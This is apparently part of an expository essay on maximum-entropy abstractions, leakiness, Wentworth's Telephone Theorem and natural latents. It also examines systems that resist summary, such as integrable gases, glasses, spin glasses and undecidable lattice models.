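In this definition, a system has a detailed state $x$, a very long list of numbers, and a distribution $p(x)$ over possible states. An abstraction $a$ is a much shorter list. Millidge uses maximum entropy to work out what someone who knows only $a$ should expect. The maximum entropy system $m(a)$ is the most spread-out distribution over detailed states consistent with $a$. If $a$ is the average energy of a gas, $m(a)$ is the Boltzmann distribution.

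A query $Q$ converts a distribution over states into a distribution over answers. The leakiness of the abstraction for that query is the relative entropy from the true answers to the answers computed from $a$:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = D\big(Q(p)\,\|\,Q(m(a))\big) .$$

For a set of queries, the overall leakiness is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each query. The name comes from a saying among programmers that all abstractions leak. An abstraction is perfect for a set of queries if its leakiness is zero. This is easy to achieve for trivial queries, since every abstraction is perfect for a query that returns the same answer for every system.

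For a box of nitrogen at room temperature, $a$ could be the temperature and the number of molecules. According to $m(a)$, each molecule has a 15.9% chance of moving to the right faster than about 300 metres per second, which is one standard deviation of its velocity in that direction. One possible query is whether the share of such fast molecules in the box is within one percentage point of 15.9%. If the true answer is yes, the leakiness is $-\log$ of the probability that $m(a)$ assigns to "yes". With 1,000 molecules, that probability is 61% and the leakiness is 0.49. With 10,000, they are 99.4% and 0.006, and for a litre of gas the leakiness is practically zero.

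The temperature helps only a little in predicting whether one particular molecule is moving to the right that fast. The leakiness is 1.84 if it is and 0.17 if it isn't, which averages 0.44 over all the molecules. Someone who knew nothing about the gas and guessed 50% would score 0.69, and adding more molecules doesn't improve the prediction.

These figures compare $m(a)$ with the actual state of the gas, but $p(x)$ could also describe what an observer believes about the gas. If the observer knows only the temperature and the number of molecules, $p$ and $m(a)$ are the same distribution, and the leakiness is zero even for the query about a single molecule. Leakiness is therefore informative only if $p$ includes knowledge that the abstraction leaves out.

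### A guarantee for every query

A standard result called the data processing inequality connects leakiness to the convergence in step 3. Applying the same query to two distributions can't increase the relative entropy between them, so

$$\mathcal{L}_Q \le D\big(p\,\|\,m(a)\big)$$

for every query. The right-hand side is the leakiness for what Millidge calls the reconstruction query, which asks for the whole distribution. Choosing the abstraction that leaks least for this query amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, a standard method in statistics. Other queries need less information, and an abstraction that leaks badly for the reconstruction query may still be good enough for them.

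This inequality is a good reason to accept much of step 4. The total of 100 waits between the Geiger counter's clicks has a relative entropy of only 0.0033 to the normal curve with the same mean and variance. We can therefore use the mean and variance alone to answer any question about the total with a leakiness of at most 0.0033.

However, an answer can have very low leakiness and still be badly wrong about a rare event. The normal curve understates the chance that the 100 waits take at least 200 seconds by a factor of more than 100 million. Leakiness weights this error by the event's tiny true probability, so the result is only about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. An insurer worried about bankruptcy would need a different measure. The guarantee also covers only questions about the total, not questions such as how long the longest single wait was.

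Leakiness can also show that an abstraction is too short. The number of successes in the 100 trials with unequal chances of success has a mean of 50 and a variance of 9. If $a$ contains only the number of trials and the mean, $m(a)$ is a binomial distribution with a variance of 25, and the leakiness for the reconstruction query is about 0.19. Adding the variance to $a$ removes nearly all of this leakiness.

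### Parameters and sufficient statistics

Millidge calls an abstraction "universally perfect" if it is perfect for every possible query, which requires $p$ to equal $m(a)$. Millidge equates such abstractions with sufficient statistics and concludes that "sufficient statistics can only exist for maximum entropy distributions". That conclusion is too strong, partly because it blurs the difference between a parameter, which specifies a distribution, and a statistic, which is calculated from data.

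A statistic is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about the unknown parameters. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 100 times and gets 90 heads. If the coin lands heads with probability $\alpha$, every sequence with 90 heads has the same probability, $\alpha^{90}(1-\alpha)^{10}$. The number of heads is therefore sufficient, because the order of the tosses adds no information about $\alpha$.

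Maximum entropy distributions have short sufficient statistics because of their exponential form. If $n$ independent observations come from $k\,m(y)\,e^{-\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(y)}$, where $m(y)$ is the measure, their joint density is

$$k^n \Big[\prod_j m(y_j)\Big] \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \sum_j f_i(y_j)\Big) .$$

The data provide information about the unknown $\lambda_i$ only through the totals $\sum_j f_i(y_j)$. For a normal distribution, these are the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares. A statistician could reduce a million heights to those two totals without losing any information about the mean or variance.

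The converse is the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, which Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman proved separately in 1935 and 1936. It applies to independent observations from one distribution with a smooth density, whose range of possible values does not depend on the parameters. If a sufficient statistic has a fixed length however large the sample, and changes continuously with the data, the distribution must have the exponential form. Without the continuity condition, a single number could always be a sufficient statistic, because any number of decimals can be packed into one by interleaving their digits.

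The theorem concerns only statistics of fixed length, since a complete list of the data is always sufficient. And if the range of the data depends on a parameter, a distribution can have a fixed-length sufficient statistic without having the exponential form. Suppose a bus comes every $\theta$ minutes and a passenger turns up at random times, so that each wait is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $\theta$. The joint density of $n$ waits is $\theta^{-n}$ if the longest is no more than $\theta$, and zero otherwise. The longest wait is therefore sufficient, and the other waits add no information about $\theta$. If the longest of 20 waits is 14.2 minutes, a good estimate of $\theta$ is $14.2 \times 21/20$, or 14.9 minutes.

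A flat distribution does have maximum entropy between fixed bounds, but the longest value would also be sufficient if the density were $2x/\theta^2$, which isn't flat. And every density has maximum entropy under some constraint, so Millidge's claim would be trivially true if any constraint were allowed.

Conversely, a distribution can have few parameters without having a short sufficient statistic. Suppose the lamp that flashes at random onto a long wall is at an unknown position $c$ along the wall and an unknown distance $w$ from it. The flashes follow a Cauchy distribution with these two parameters, and the joint density of $n$ flashes is

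$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{w}{\pi\left[w^2 + (x_j - c)^2\right]} .$$

The product of the bracketed terms is a polynomial in $c$ with roots $x_j \pm iw$. These roots give the position of every flash, so a sufficient statistic can discard at most the order of the flashes. The same is true of the Gumbel distribution if both its parameters are unknown.

This is less serious in practice than it sounds. If the lamp's distance from the wall is known, the median of many flashes retains $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the Fisher information about the lamp's position along the wall, so a single number can replace ten thousand with a modest loss. But a summary is useful only if we can both answer our questions from its parameters and estimate those parameters from the available data.

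### Why distance helps

Step 4 also depends on people asking about whole distributions more often than about single members. Millidge's explanation is that observers are usually far from the parts, so any influence reaches them through a long chain of interactions, each of which adds noise.

Suppose a line of people pass on a yes-or-no message, and each has a 1% chance of reversing it. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, the original message contains one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. This falls to 0.92 bits after one person, 0.56 after ten, 0.013 after a hundred, and about a billionth of a bit after five hundred. But if each person were half as likely to make a mistake as the one before, about 0.86 bits would survive however long the line became.

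John Wentworth turned this observation into a theorem, named after the children's game, in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). Let $M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots$ be a Markov chain, so that each message depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it. The best summary of what $M_n$ reveals about the original message is the forecast

$$f_n(M_n) = P(M_1 \mid M_n) ,$$

which is a whole probability distribution for $M_1$. The theorem states that these forecasts settle down as $n$ grows, so that forecasts from successive messages become almost the same.

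The proof starts from the mutual information $I(M_1; M_n)$. It can never rise along the chain and never fall below zero, so if it is finite at the start, it must approach a limit. For any later message $M_{n+k}$,

$$I(M_1; M_n) - I(M_1; M_{n+k}) = I(M_1; M_n \mid M_{n+k}) .$$

The left side approaches zero as $n$ grows, so someone who already has the later message learns almost nothing more about $M_1$ from the earlier one. The forecast from both messages is therefore nearly the same as the forecast from the later one alone. It is exactly the same as the forecast from the earlier one alone, because the later message is only a noisy copy of the earlier one. So the two separate forecasts must nearly agree.

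If some stage of the chain loses no information, the forecasts before and after it are exactly equal. Wentworth calls this equality a deterministic constraint. In a box of gas, the messages could be snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. The constraints are then the number of molecules, the volume and the total energy, and chaos eventually erases all other information. Physicists already used conserved quantities in this way to predict a gas at much later times. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth explains that the theorem extends the idea to distance in any direction, such as through the layers of air between a hot toaster and a thermometer.

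### How much does the Telephone Theorem establish?

Wentworth summarised the theorem by saying that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run. He also gave a counterexample to a literal reading, in which someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, with an independent error of about 1 millimetre in each, and then throws the original away. They cut two more to match each of those, and so on. No string is ever an exact copy, and with only one string per generation, the typical error would reach 10 millimetres after 100 generations.

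With doubling, however, the average length in generation $n$ has an error with variance $1 - 2^{-n}$ square millimetres, so its standard deviation never exceeds 1 millimetre. The average keeps changing, but by smaller and smaller amounts, typically 0.02 millimetres between the tenth and eleventh generations. Much of the information about the original survives, even though no quantity is conserved exactly. Wentworth suspects that every constraint that holds only in the limit depends on averaging out independent errors in this way. If so, the law of large numbers would explain why much of the information that reaches a distant observer survives.

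A more damaging objection is that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) prove the theorem in full and review Wentworth's wider programme. In an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, they point out that the theorem also holds for a chain that copies everything perfectly, in which case the "summary" contains the entire original message. Wentworth had written that the existence of short summaries of distant systems was now "basically proven". He replied that he had been a bit overexcited, and that deterministic constraints arguably don't have to be few in number.

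A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* called the mathematics "pretty tautological", because it amounts to saying that a forecast contains whatever information is useful for forecasting and that nobody can keep losing information forever. The commenter also noted that the theorem describes what someone far away needs to keep to infer the starting state. A person standing next to a machine usually has the reverse problem of deciding what to record about it to predict its distant effects.

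Chan and colleagues also doubt that infinite distance is the relevant case. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases it long before it could reach another galaxy. The useful abstractions are therefore the ones that survive a moderate distance, where the theorem gives no guarantee. Wentworth agreed, and later said the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. For step 4, the theorem is best taken as a precise description of how detail fades, while the few conserved quantities in a gas come from physics.

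### From distance back to maximum entropy

Millidge assumes that whatever reaches a distant observer has a maximum entropy form. Wentworth offered two arguments for something similar in *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022) but described neither as fully satisfying.

The first argument builds on the Telephone Theorem. Each forecast of $M_1$ is a weighted average of the forecasts from the stage before, so its entropy is at least the weighted average of theirs. Some quantities may keep the same expected value at every stage. Wentworth expects entropy to rise otherwise, until the forecast is the maximum entropy distribution with those expected values, using the original distribution of $M_1$ as the measure. He calls this hand-wavy but reports that it worked when he checked it on small systems.

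Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't imply that only a few expected values matter. Suppose a surveyor marks where one flash from the lamp hits the wall, and a line of colleagues pass on the coordinate without error. That number is all the information the last colleague receives about where the lamp is. The resulting forecast is the original distribution of the lamp's position multiplied by a Cauchy curve centred on the mark. No fixed, finite list of constraints gives the right exponential form for every possible mark, so a summary of one number can still need infinitely many constraints in its maximum entropy description.

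Wentworth's second argument involves many variables at once. One is picked at random and redrawn from its distribution given all the others, and this step is repeated many times. The repetition soon erases information stored in only one variable but preserves information stored in many. Wentworth described what is left by extending the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem from independent observations to networks in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. If such a network has a short sufficient statistic, its distribution has the exponential form, apart from a small set of exceptional variables.

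Chan and colleagues proved this extension. But applying it to the surviving information requires another theorem, about how the distribution breaks up into local pieces after the redrawing. Wentworth told them that his proof of that theorem was wrong, and he put the chance that the whole statement was false at 80%. The extension also assumes that a short summary exists, which is the main thing step 4 needs to explain. Maximum entropy therefore remains an assumption in Millidge's account of distance, except in cases such as a gas, where there are independent reasons for it.

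### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work relies less on distance and more on repetition. He argued in *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* that a good abstraction is information that appears in many places. For example, anyone can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small chunk of it. Given the rotation, the rattling of atoms in one chunk gives no information about the rattling in a distant one.

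Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into a definition. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. For two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, a latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is known.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

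A standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two well-separated regions of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either one gives the temperature of both. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region provide no further information about those in the other.

The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. The proof is short in the exact case. If $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is known, yet $\Lambda'$ can be calculated from either of them. A quantity that is a function of each of two independent variables can't vary, so $\Lambda$ must fix the value of $\Lambda'$. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it contains everything the two observations redundantly share, and only information that every mediating latent must also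 contain. Any two natural latents for the same observations therefore contain the same information.

The theorem also tolerates errors. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the relative entropy by which mediation fails, and let $\epsilon_2$ be the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after seeing either observation. Then the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ given $\Lambda$ is at most $\epsilon_1 + 2\epsilon_2$. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Either batch almost always shows whether heads or tails has the majority in the other, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The bias mediates exactly, so $\epsilon_1 = 0$ and the uncertainty about the majority given the bias is at most about 0.12 bits. The bound applies to finite data, which partly answers the objection about infinite limits.

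The coin example also shows that a continuous quantity may not satisfy both conditions exactly. The majority is redundant but doesn't mediate, because even when the majority is known, 900 heads in one batch make about 900 in the other much more likely. The bias mediates but isn't exactly redundant, because a finite number of tosses can't determine all its decimal places. A gas has the same problem on a finer scale. A cubic millimetre of air contains enough molecules to determine the temperature to about 1.5 millionths of a degree. If the latent is the temperature rounded to a thousandth of a degree, mediation fails because two such regions still share several further digits. Redundancy fails if the latent includes many more digits than a region can determine. With sensible rounding, the errors add up to a bit or two, which is small compared with the 20 or so bits the regions share if the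 temperature could have been anywhere in a ten-degree range.

A looser definition replaces redundancy with the requirement that, once one observation is known, the other adds nothing about the latent. Latents that meet this definition are called stochastic, and they are easier to look for in data because each of the three variables mediates between the other two. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"), that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, so does an approximate latent of the stricter kind. They wrote their 2025 paper for the stricter kind partly because this result seemed to make the choice harmless. They then found a fatal flaw in the proof, which they acknowledged in an update to the post announcing *Natural Latents*, and published a new proof in August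 2026. The flaw did not affect the paper's theorems, which assume the stricter definition.

### Translation between observers

Natural latents give another reason to expect useful abstractions, one that doesn't depend on maximum entropy. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent will be a function of Bob's, whatever his is. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. The main theorem shows that being natural is sufficient. It is also necessary, because Bob's latent could be $X_1$ or it could be $X_2$, so Alice's must be a function of each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition.

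Bob could be a scientist with a future theory, a person from another culture or an AI system. If his theory explains how distant parts of a gas are related, it must contain the temperature in some form, up to the errors in the approximation. This supports step 4 because it gives people with different questions a reason to rely on the same few numbers.

But the guarantee requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same observations, and Chan and colleagues had already criticised Wentworth's earlier definitions for depending on this choice. In their example, two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right, so either particle's position reveals which side they are on. Someone who records the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them may find no redundancy. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local,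 which strongly favours dividing the world into patches of space. His critics were not persuaded that every reasonable description divides the world this way.

They also objected that information theory ignores how hard a calculation is. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Scrambling a record with one of these preserves all its information but makes it useless. Similarly, Bob's latent could determine Alice's even though neither could ever do the translation. Wentworth agreed and said he was already working mainly on this problem.

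A natural latent can be long. For two copies of the same novel, it is the entire text, since either copy reveals the text and the copies share nothing else. In contrast, two regions of a still gas share only a few numbers, because collisions scramble nearly everything else they might have had in common.

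## Which systems keep too much detail to be summarised this way?

Some gases retain details of their initial state even after many collisions. In 2006, Toshiya Kinoshita, Trevor Wenger and David Weiss made a gas whose atoms collided thousands of times without approaching the usual equilibrium. Other systems freeze before they can lose the details of their past, and in living things and computers, one small detail can change the whole outcome.

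### Too many conserved quantities

Suppose 100 identical beads slide without friction around a circular wire, half of them clockwise at 1 metre per second and half anticlockwise at the same speed. When two beads with velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$ collide elastically, the conservation of momentum and energy requires

$$v_1 + v_2 = v_1' + v_2', \qquad v_1^2 + v_2^2 = v_1'^2 + v_2'^2 .$$

These equations have only two solutions, one in which the beads keep their velocities and one in which they swap them. The beads can't keep their velocities without passing through each other, so they swap, and the list of 100 velocities is the same after any number of collisions. If we knew only the total energy and momentum, maximum entropy would give a normal distribution, in which 38% of the beads move slower than half a metre per second, but in fact none of these beads ever does.

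Physicists call a system integrable if it has a conserved quantity for every degree of freedom, meaning every independent way its parts can move. Kinoshita, Wenger and Weiss built a nearly integrable system. According to Penn State's *Gases in One Dimension* (2006), they used laser beams to form 3,000 parallel tubes, with an average of 110 very cold rubidium atoms in each. The tubes' 40-nanometre radius was so narrow that the atoms could move only lengthwise. Another set of beams sent half the atoms left and half right. The two groups swung back and forth like the balls in a Newton's cradle, meeting twice in every 13-millisecond cycle. After each atom had collided 10,000 times, the atoms still swung as far as at the start.

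*Prethermalization and universal dynamics in near-integrable quantum systems* (2016) reports that the same starting state, prepared in a three-dimensional gas, reached a thermal distribution within a few collisions. Two atoms colliding in three dimensions have six velocity components, and momentum and energy conservation fix only four combinations of them. The direction of the rebound can therefore vary, which lets collisions scramble the velocities. On a line there are two velocities and two conservation laws, so nothing can vary. Unlike beads, the quantum atoms sometimes pass through each other, but for identical atoms this has the same effect as swapping velocities.

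In 2007, Marcos Rigol and three colleagues proposed a distribution for integrable systems, the generalised Gibbs ensemble. It is the maximum entropy distribution with every relevant conserved quantity $I_j$ as a constraint:

$$p = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_j \lambda_j I_j\Big) .$$

If energy is the only conserved quantity, this is the Boltzmann distribution. For the beads, the $I_j$ could be the sum of the velocities, the sum of their squares, and so on up to the sum of their hundredth powers, which together determine the whole list of velocities. Step 3 of Millidge's argument still formally holds, but the number of parameters grows with the number of particles.

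Physicists can shorten the list for a large gas by replacing it with a smooth curve. Generalised hydrodynamics, the theory they use to model the cradle, tracks the distribution of rapidities, which are velocities adjusted for the atoms' interactions. The theory uses a whole curve to describe the gas at each point along the tube, while five numbers are enough for an ordinary moving gas.

Exact integrability is easily broken. If the beads alternated between 1 gram and 2 grams, a head-on collision with each bead moving at 1 metre per second would send the lighter one back at 1.67 metres per second and the heavier one back at 0.33, and later collisions would keep producing new speeds. *Dipolar physics* (2022) describes a version of the cradle with magnetic dysprosium atoms, in which experimenters adjust the long-range magnetic force to break integrability and study how equilibrium returns. But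 a gas that is only nearly integrable can keep its details for a long time. In simulations described in *The Theory of Generalised Hydrodynamics for the One-dimensional Bose Gas* (2023), the gas did not reach thermal equilibrium even in a trap that weakly broke integrability. Many collisions are therefore not enough for step 1, although Weiss noted that only a handful of many-particle integrable systems are known.

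### Frozen history

A glass forms when a liquid cools until its molecules can barely rearrange, before they have reached equilibrium. In 1963, André Kovacs published an experiment with polyvinyl acetate, the polymer in wood glue. He cooled a sample well below 30 °C, waited until it had shrunk to its equilibrium volume for 30 °C, and then warmed it to 30 °C. The temperature, pressure and volume were then all at their equilibrium values. A gas in that condition would have stayed as it was, but the polymer swelled and then slowly shrank back.

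Two samples can therefore have the same temperature, pressure and volume and still behave differently afterwards. Engineers often add a fourth number, the fictive temperature, which is the temperature at which the glass's present structure would be in equilibrium. If they inferred it from the volume of Kovacs's sample, they would get 30 °C and wrongly predict no change.

In a spin glass, the frozen detail is in the interactions. One example is copper with a few manganese atoms scattered through it. Some pairs of manganese spins tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions, depending on the distance between them. Daniel Mattis proposed a very simple model of such disorder in 1976. A version of it takes the Curie–Weiss magnet, in which every spin influences every other equally, and gives each spin $s_i$ a fixed random sign $\xi_i = \pm 1$. The probability of an arrangement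 is then proportional to

$$\exp\left\{\frac{\left(\sum_i \xi_i s_i\right)^2}{2nT}\right\} .$$

Replacing each $s_i$ with $\xi_i s_i$ turns this into the ordinary magnet, so the temperature determines the energy and heat capacity exactly as before. But it doesn't determine whether two particular spins are likely to align. At $T = 0.8$, two spins point the same way with probability 75% if their signs match and 25% if they don't. Someone who knows only the temperature can predict whether they align with no better than 50% accuracy. Knowing the probability for every pair requires a list of signs with almost as many entries as there are spins.

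Real spin glasses are harder to describe because their interactions conflict. If three spins each tend to point opposite to the other two, at least one pair must still point the same way, and six of the eight arrangements tie for the lowest energy. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, every pair of spins has its own random interaction. As the number of spins grows, the lowest energy per spin approaches the same value, about −0.763 in the usual units, for almost every sample.

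But some large-scale properties differ between samples however large the samples are. One is the distribution of how closely two independent snapshots of the same sample agree at a low temperature. Giorgio Parisi needed a whole function to describe the average of this distribution across samples. So adding more spins averages out the disorder for some properties but not for others.

### When one small detail matters

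Sickle-cell disease results from a change of one base, from A to T, in the gene for part of the haemoglobin molecule. A human cell's DNA contains about six billion pairs of bases. The change turns an A–T pair into a T–A pair, so the totals of the four bases stay the same, and no summary of those totals could reveal it. In people who inherit the change from both parents, haemoglobin molecules clump when oxygen is low and bend red blood cells into stiff sickle shapes.

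The detail survives because the body copies it. If $n$ quantities each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right] .$$

A red blood cell contains about 270 million haemoglobin molecules. If each had its own independent defects, $\rho$ would be zero and the defects would almost vanish from the average. But the molecules all come from the same two copies of one gene. A change in both copies affects every molecule, so $\rho$ is 1 and the average is as variable as a single molecule.

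The detail is also lost slowly, because cells correct most copying errors. A given DNA base changes about once in 80 million generations, so the chance that it has changed after 1,000 generations is about 1 in 80,000.

Computers preserve details even more reliably, and a rare failure can have a large effect. In a Belgian election in 2003, a voting computer in Schaerbeek gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. Experts found no fault in the program and concluded that one bit in the computer's memory had probably flipped. The number 4,096 is $2^{12}$, the value of the thirteenth binary digit.

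Inside a memory chip, aggregation works much as Millidge describes. A typical memory cell stores a bit as the charge of tens of thousands of electrons, and nobody needs to know where each electron is. But what a bit does depends on its position, so summary statistics for all the bits can be useless. For example, a program might report whether a file has an odd number of 1s, and changing any one bit would change the answer. For 1,000 random bits, the number of 1s is close to a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a variance of 250. Given only these two parameters, odd and even are equally likely. Their leakiness for this query is therefore $\log 2$, or 0.69, the same as for guessing.

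Many everyday concepts concern systems of this kind. The weights of adult male tigers may follow a bell curve, but nobody could learn from its mean and variance that tigers have stripes or eat meat. Ecologists use the log series to summarise how many individuals each species has, but they have to sort the animals into species before they can fit it, so the calculation can't explain the concept of a species. Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, give species counts as an example of a large-scale description that scientists chose by intuition, despite the great variety within each species.

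Natural latents fit these concepts better than limiting distributions do, since a biologist can learn most of what tigers have in common from a few tigers. But the shared information may be millions of symbols long, like the text of a novel.

### Aggregates made of aggregates

Millidge's idea of layered aggregation, where the distributions at one level become the parts of the next, is a possible reply. He suggests that the layers could build up "composite" constraints, more complicated than a mean or a variance, with fairly few parameters.

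This works in some cases. In a moving gas, the local density, velocity and temperature summarise the molecules in each small region, and these quantities obey the equations of fluid flow. Car accidents are a statistical example. Suppose each driver's yearly number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution, but the expected number $\lambda$ varies between drivers. If $\lambda$ follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, the number of accidents for a randomly chosen driver follows a negative binomial distribution, which has only two parameters. About 44% of drivers have no accidents in a year, compared with 37% if $\lambda$ were 1 for every driver.

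But the second level is simple here only because the drivers' risks follow a simple distribution. In general, if $X$ is the number of accidents for a randomly chosen driver, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z^X\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(z-1)}\right] .$$

The right side, as a function of $z$, determines the distribution of $\lambda$, so the distribution of accident counts retains every detail of how risk varies between drivers. If that variation is complicated, no short list of parameters will describe the second level exactly. Adding up all the drivers' accidents would hide the variation, but an insurer needs to know it to set individual premiums.

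Millidge proposes a score for how hard a distribution is to summarise. He approximates the distribution with a weighted mixture of normal curves, chooses the mixture whose weights have the lowest entropy, and uses that entropy as the score. A single normal curve scores zero. The choice of normal curves is a problem. The exponential distribution needs only one parameter, but no finite mixture of normal curves can reproduce it, because every normal curve extends below zero. The score therefore depends on how closely a distribution resembles a few normal curves, as well as on how short its description could be.

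In a more practical framework from Wolpert and colleagues, a scientist chooses a compressed description of a system, rules for how that description changes over time, and a way to predict some quantity of interest from it. For a flock of birds, that quantity might be the position of the flock's centre. The best choice balances predictive accuracy against the work of measuring the starting state and running the calculation. The scientist could then compress the result again to produce a hierarchy of scales. Candidate summaries can be compared this way at each level, but the framework doesn't guarantee that any of them will be both short and accurate.

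Very little of Millidge's reply has therefore been worked out. Even for a single layer, *Maxent and Abstractions* leaves open whether, under realistic approximations, the information that survives over long distances is the same as the information that survives repeated redrawing of individual variables. Organisms and computers also pose a more basic difficulty, because the effects of genes and bits depend on their order, which a higher layer would lose by averaging them.

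### Properties that no algorithm can always calculate

In some models, a single number describes a large-scale property, but no general method can derive that number from the parts. The proofs of this rely on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could use it to write a program that reads the text of any program, works out whether that program would stop if given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible. Problems that no algorithm can solve in every case are called undecidable.

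Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, applied this to the Ising lattice, a grid of spins that interact only with their neighbours. Each spin is 0 or 1, and the pattern of interactions repeats endlessly across the lattice. They designed blocks of spins that act as logic circuits. Fixing the input spins on one edge of a block forces the output spins on the opposite edge to show the correct answer when the block is in its lowest-energy state. When the blocks are joined, each row represents the next step of a computation, so the lattice's static, lowest-energy state contains the computation's entire history.

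They then added "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are all 0 or all 1 depending on the input. With large enough magnifiers, the magnetisation (here, the proportion of spins equal to 1) depends almost entirely on the course of the computation. No algorithm can calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice, because doing so would solve an undecidable problem. The same is true of the correlation length and several other standard quantities.

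Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result for quantum systems. The spectral gap is the difference between a system's lowest energy and its next lowest. Much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures depends on whether this gap vanishes as the system grows. They constructed a series of models on a square lattice, each with the same interactions everywhere. Model $n$ has a gap of at least 1 if a certain universal computer program stops on input $n$, and no gap if it runs forever.

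In these models, a never-repeating pattern of tiles creates squares of ever larger sizes, and the lowest-energy state contains a record of the program's run along one edge of each square. If the program stops, it adds a little energy in every square large enough for it to finish. The number of such squares grows with the area of the lattice, so their combined effect doesn't fade as the lattice gets larger.

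A model whose program stops looks gapless on small lattices, but a gap suddenly appears above some threshold size. No algorithm can calculate this threshold, or even an upper limit for it, for every model, because anyone with such a limit would know how long to wait before concluding that the program will never stop. Physicists therefore have no general guarantee that they can extrapolate from small samples to large ones.

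The third result bears most directly on step 3. Watson, Onorati and Cubitt (2021), in *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows*, applied renormalisation to the same models. A computer can carry out each round of coarse-graining efficiently, and every model approaches one of only two fixed points, one with a gap and one without. Yet no algorithm can always work out which. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting values grow steadily, so better measurements allow longer predictions, but here even exact starting values aren't enough. Two models can stay extremely close for an uncomputably large number of rounds and then suddenly separate. A short list of possible limits is therefore less helpful if nobody can tell which one applies.

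### What undecidability means for real materials

These proofs concern infinite systems, and a computer could in principle calculate the properties of any finite one. Gu and colleagues reply that physicists understand real materials through ideas such as phase transitions, which are exact only for infinite systems. But the infinite limit is useful because large samples usually behave like it. If a material's threshold size were far larger than any sample, its behaviour below the threshold would be what mattered in practice.

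Finite systems can still be too hard to calculate. A hundred spins have about $10^{30}$ arrangements, and checking them all would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion per second. Better methods exist for many systems, but *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties of infinite lattices to NP-complete properties of finite spin glasses, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

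The undecidable models are also very artificial, as Cubitt and colleagues and Watson and colleagues both acknowledge, and at least one of them is extremely fragile. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) studies a later version in which the particles form a chain. Special marker states divide the chain into segments, and each segment runs the program. The model gives a segment of $w$ particles an energy bonus of at most about $2^{-2^w}$, which has to balance the other energies almost perfectly. Any fixed energy penalty on the markers, however small, outweighs the bonus for all segments above a certain length. An algorithm can then determine whether there is a gap by checking only chains up to that length. For a penalty of $10^{-30}$, in units where the main interactions have a strength of about 1, the paper's bounds put that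 length at no more than seven particles. Real materials have far larger imperfections. It is unknown whether the two-dimensional models are similarly fragile, though their rigid tile pattern may make them harder to disrupt.

Undecidability also doesn't prevent anyone from measuring a large-scale property. Gu and colleagues suggest that physicists may sometimes have to take its value from experiments or simulations, without deriving it from the interactions between the parts. Step 4 could still hold then, since a measured magnetisation is as useful for answering other questions as a calculated one.

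## Are the surviving quantities objective facts?

In step 5 of his argument, Millidge claims that the parameters of a limiting distribution are objective facts about a system. "Objective" could mean several things here. The temperature of a litre of air might be objective because it doesn't depend on what anybody knows about the air, because it helps answer many different questions, or because it would still matter if people described the air with different variables. A quantity can be objective in one of these ways but not the others. For example, the number of hairs on someone's head doesn't depend on what anybody knows, but it helps answer very few questions.

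### Can ignorance explain anybody's height?

Jaynes proposed maximum entropy as a rule for reasoning from limited information. Lyon objects that this information belongs to an observer, while men's heights do not depend on what anyone knows and were close to a bell curve before anybody measured them.

Lyon argues that entropy could explain actual frequencies only if it were a physical property that things as different as steel parts and people can have, and only if it tended towards a maximum. The obvious candidate is thermodynamic entropy, which physicists calculate from measurements of heat and temperature. For a gas in equilibrium, it equals Boltzmann's constant times the Shannon entropy of the distribution over detailed states. A histogram of heights also has a Shannon entropy, but its shape can change without any heat flowing, so the second law gives no reason to expect this entropy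 to rise.

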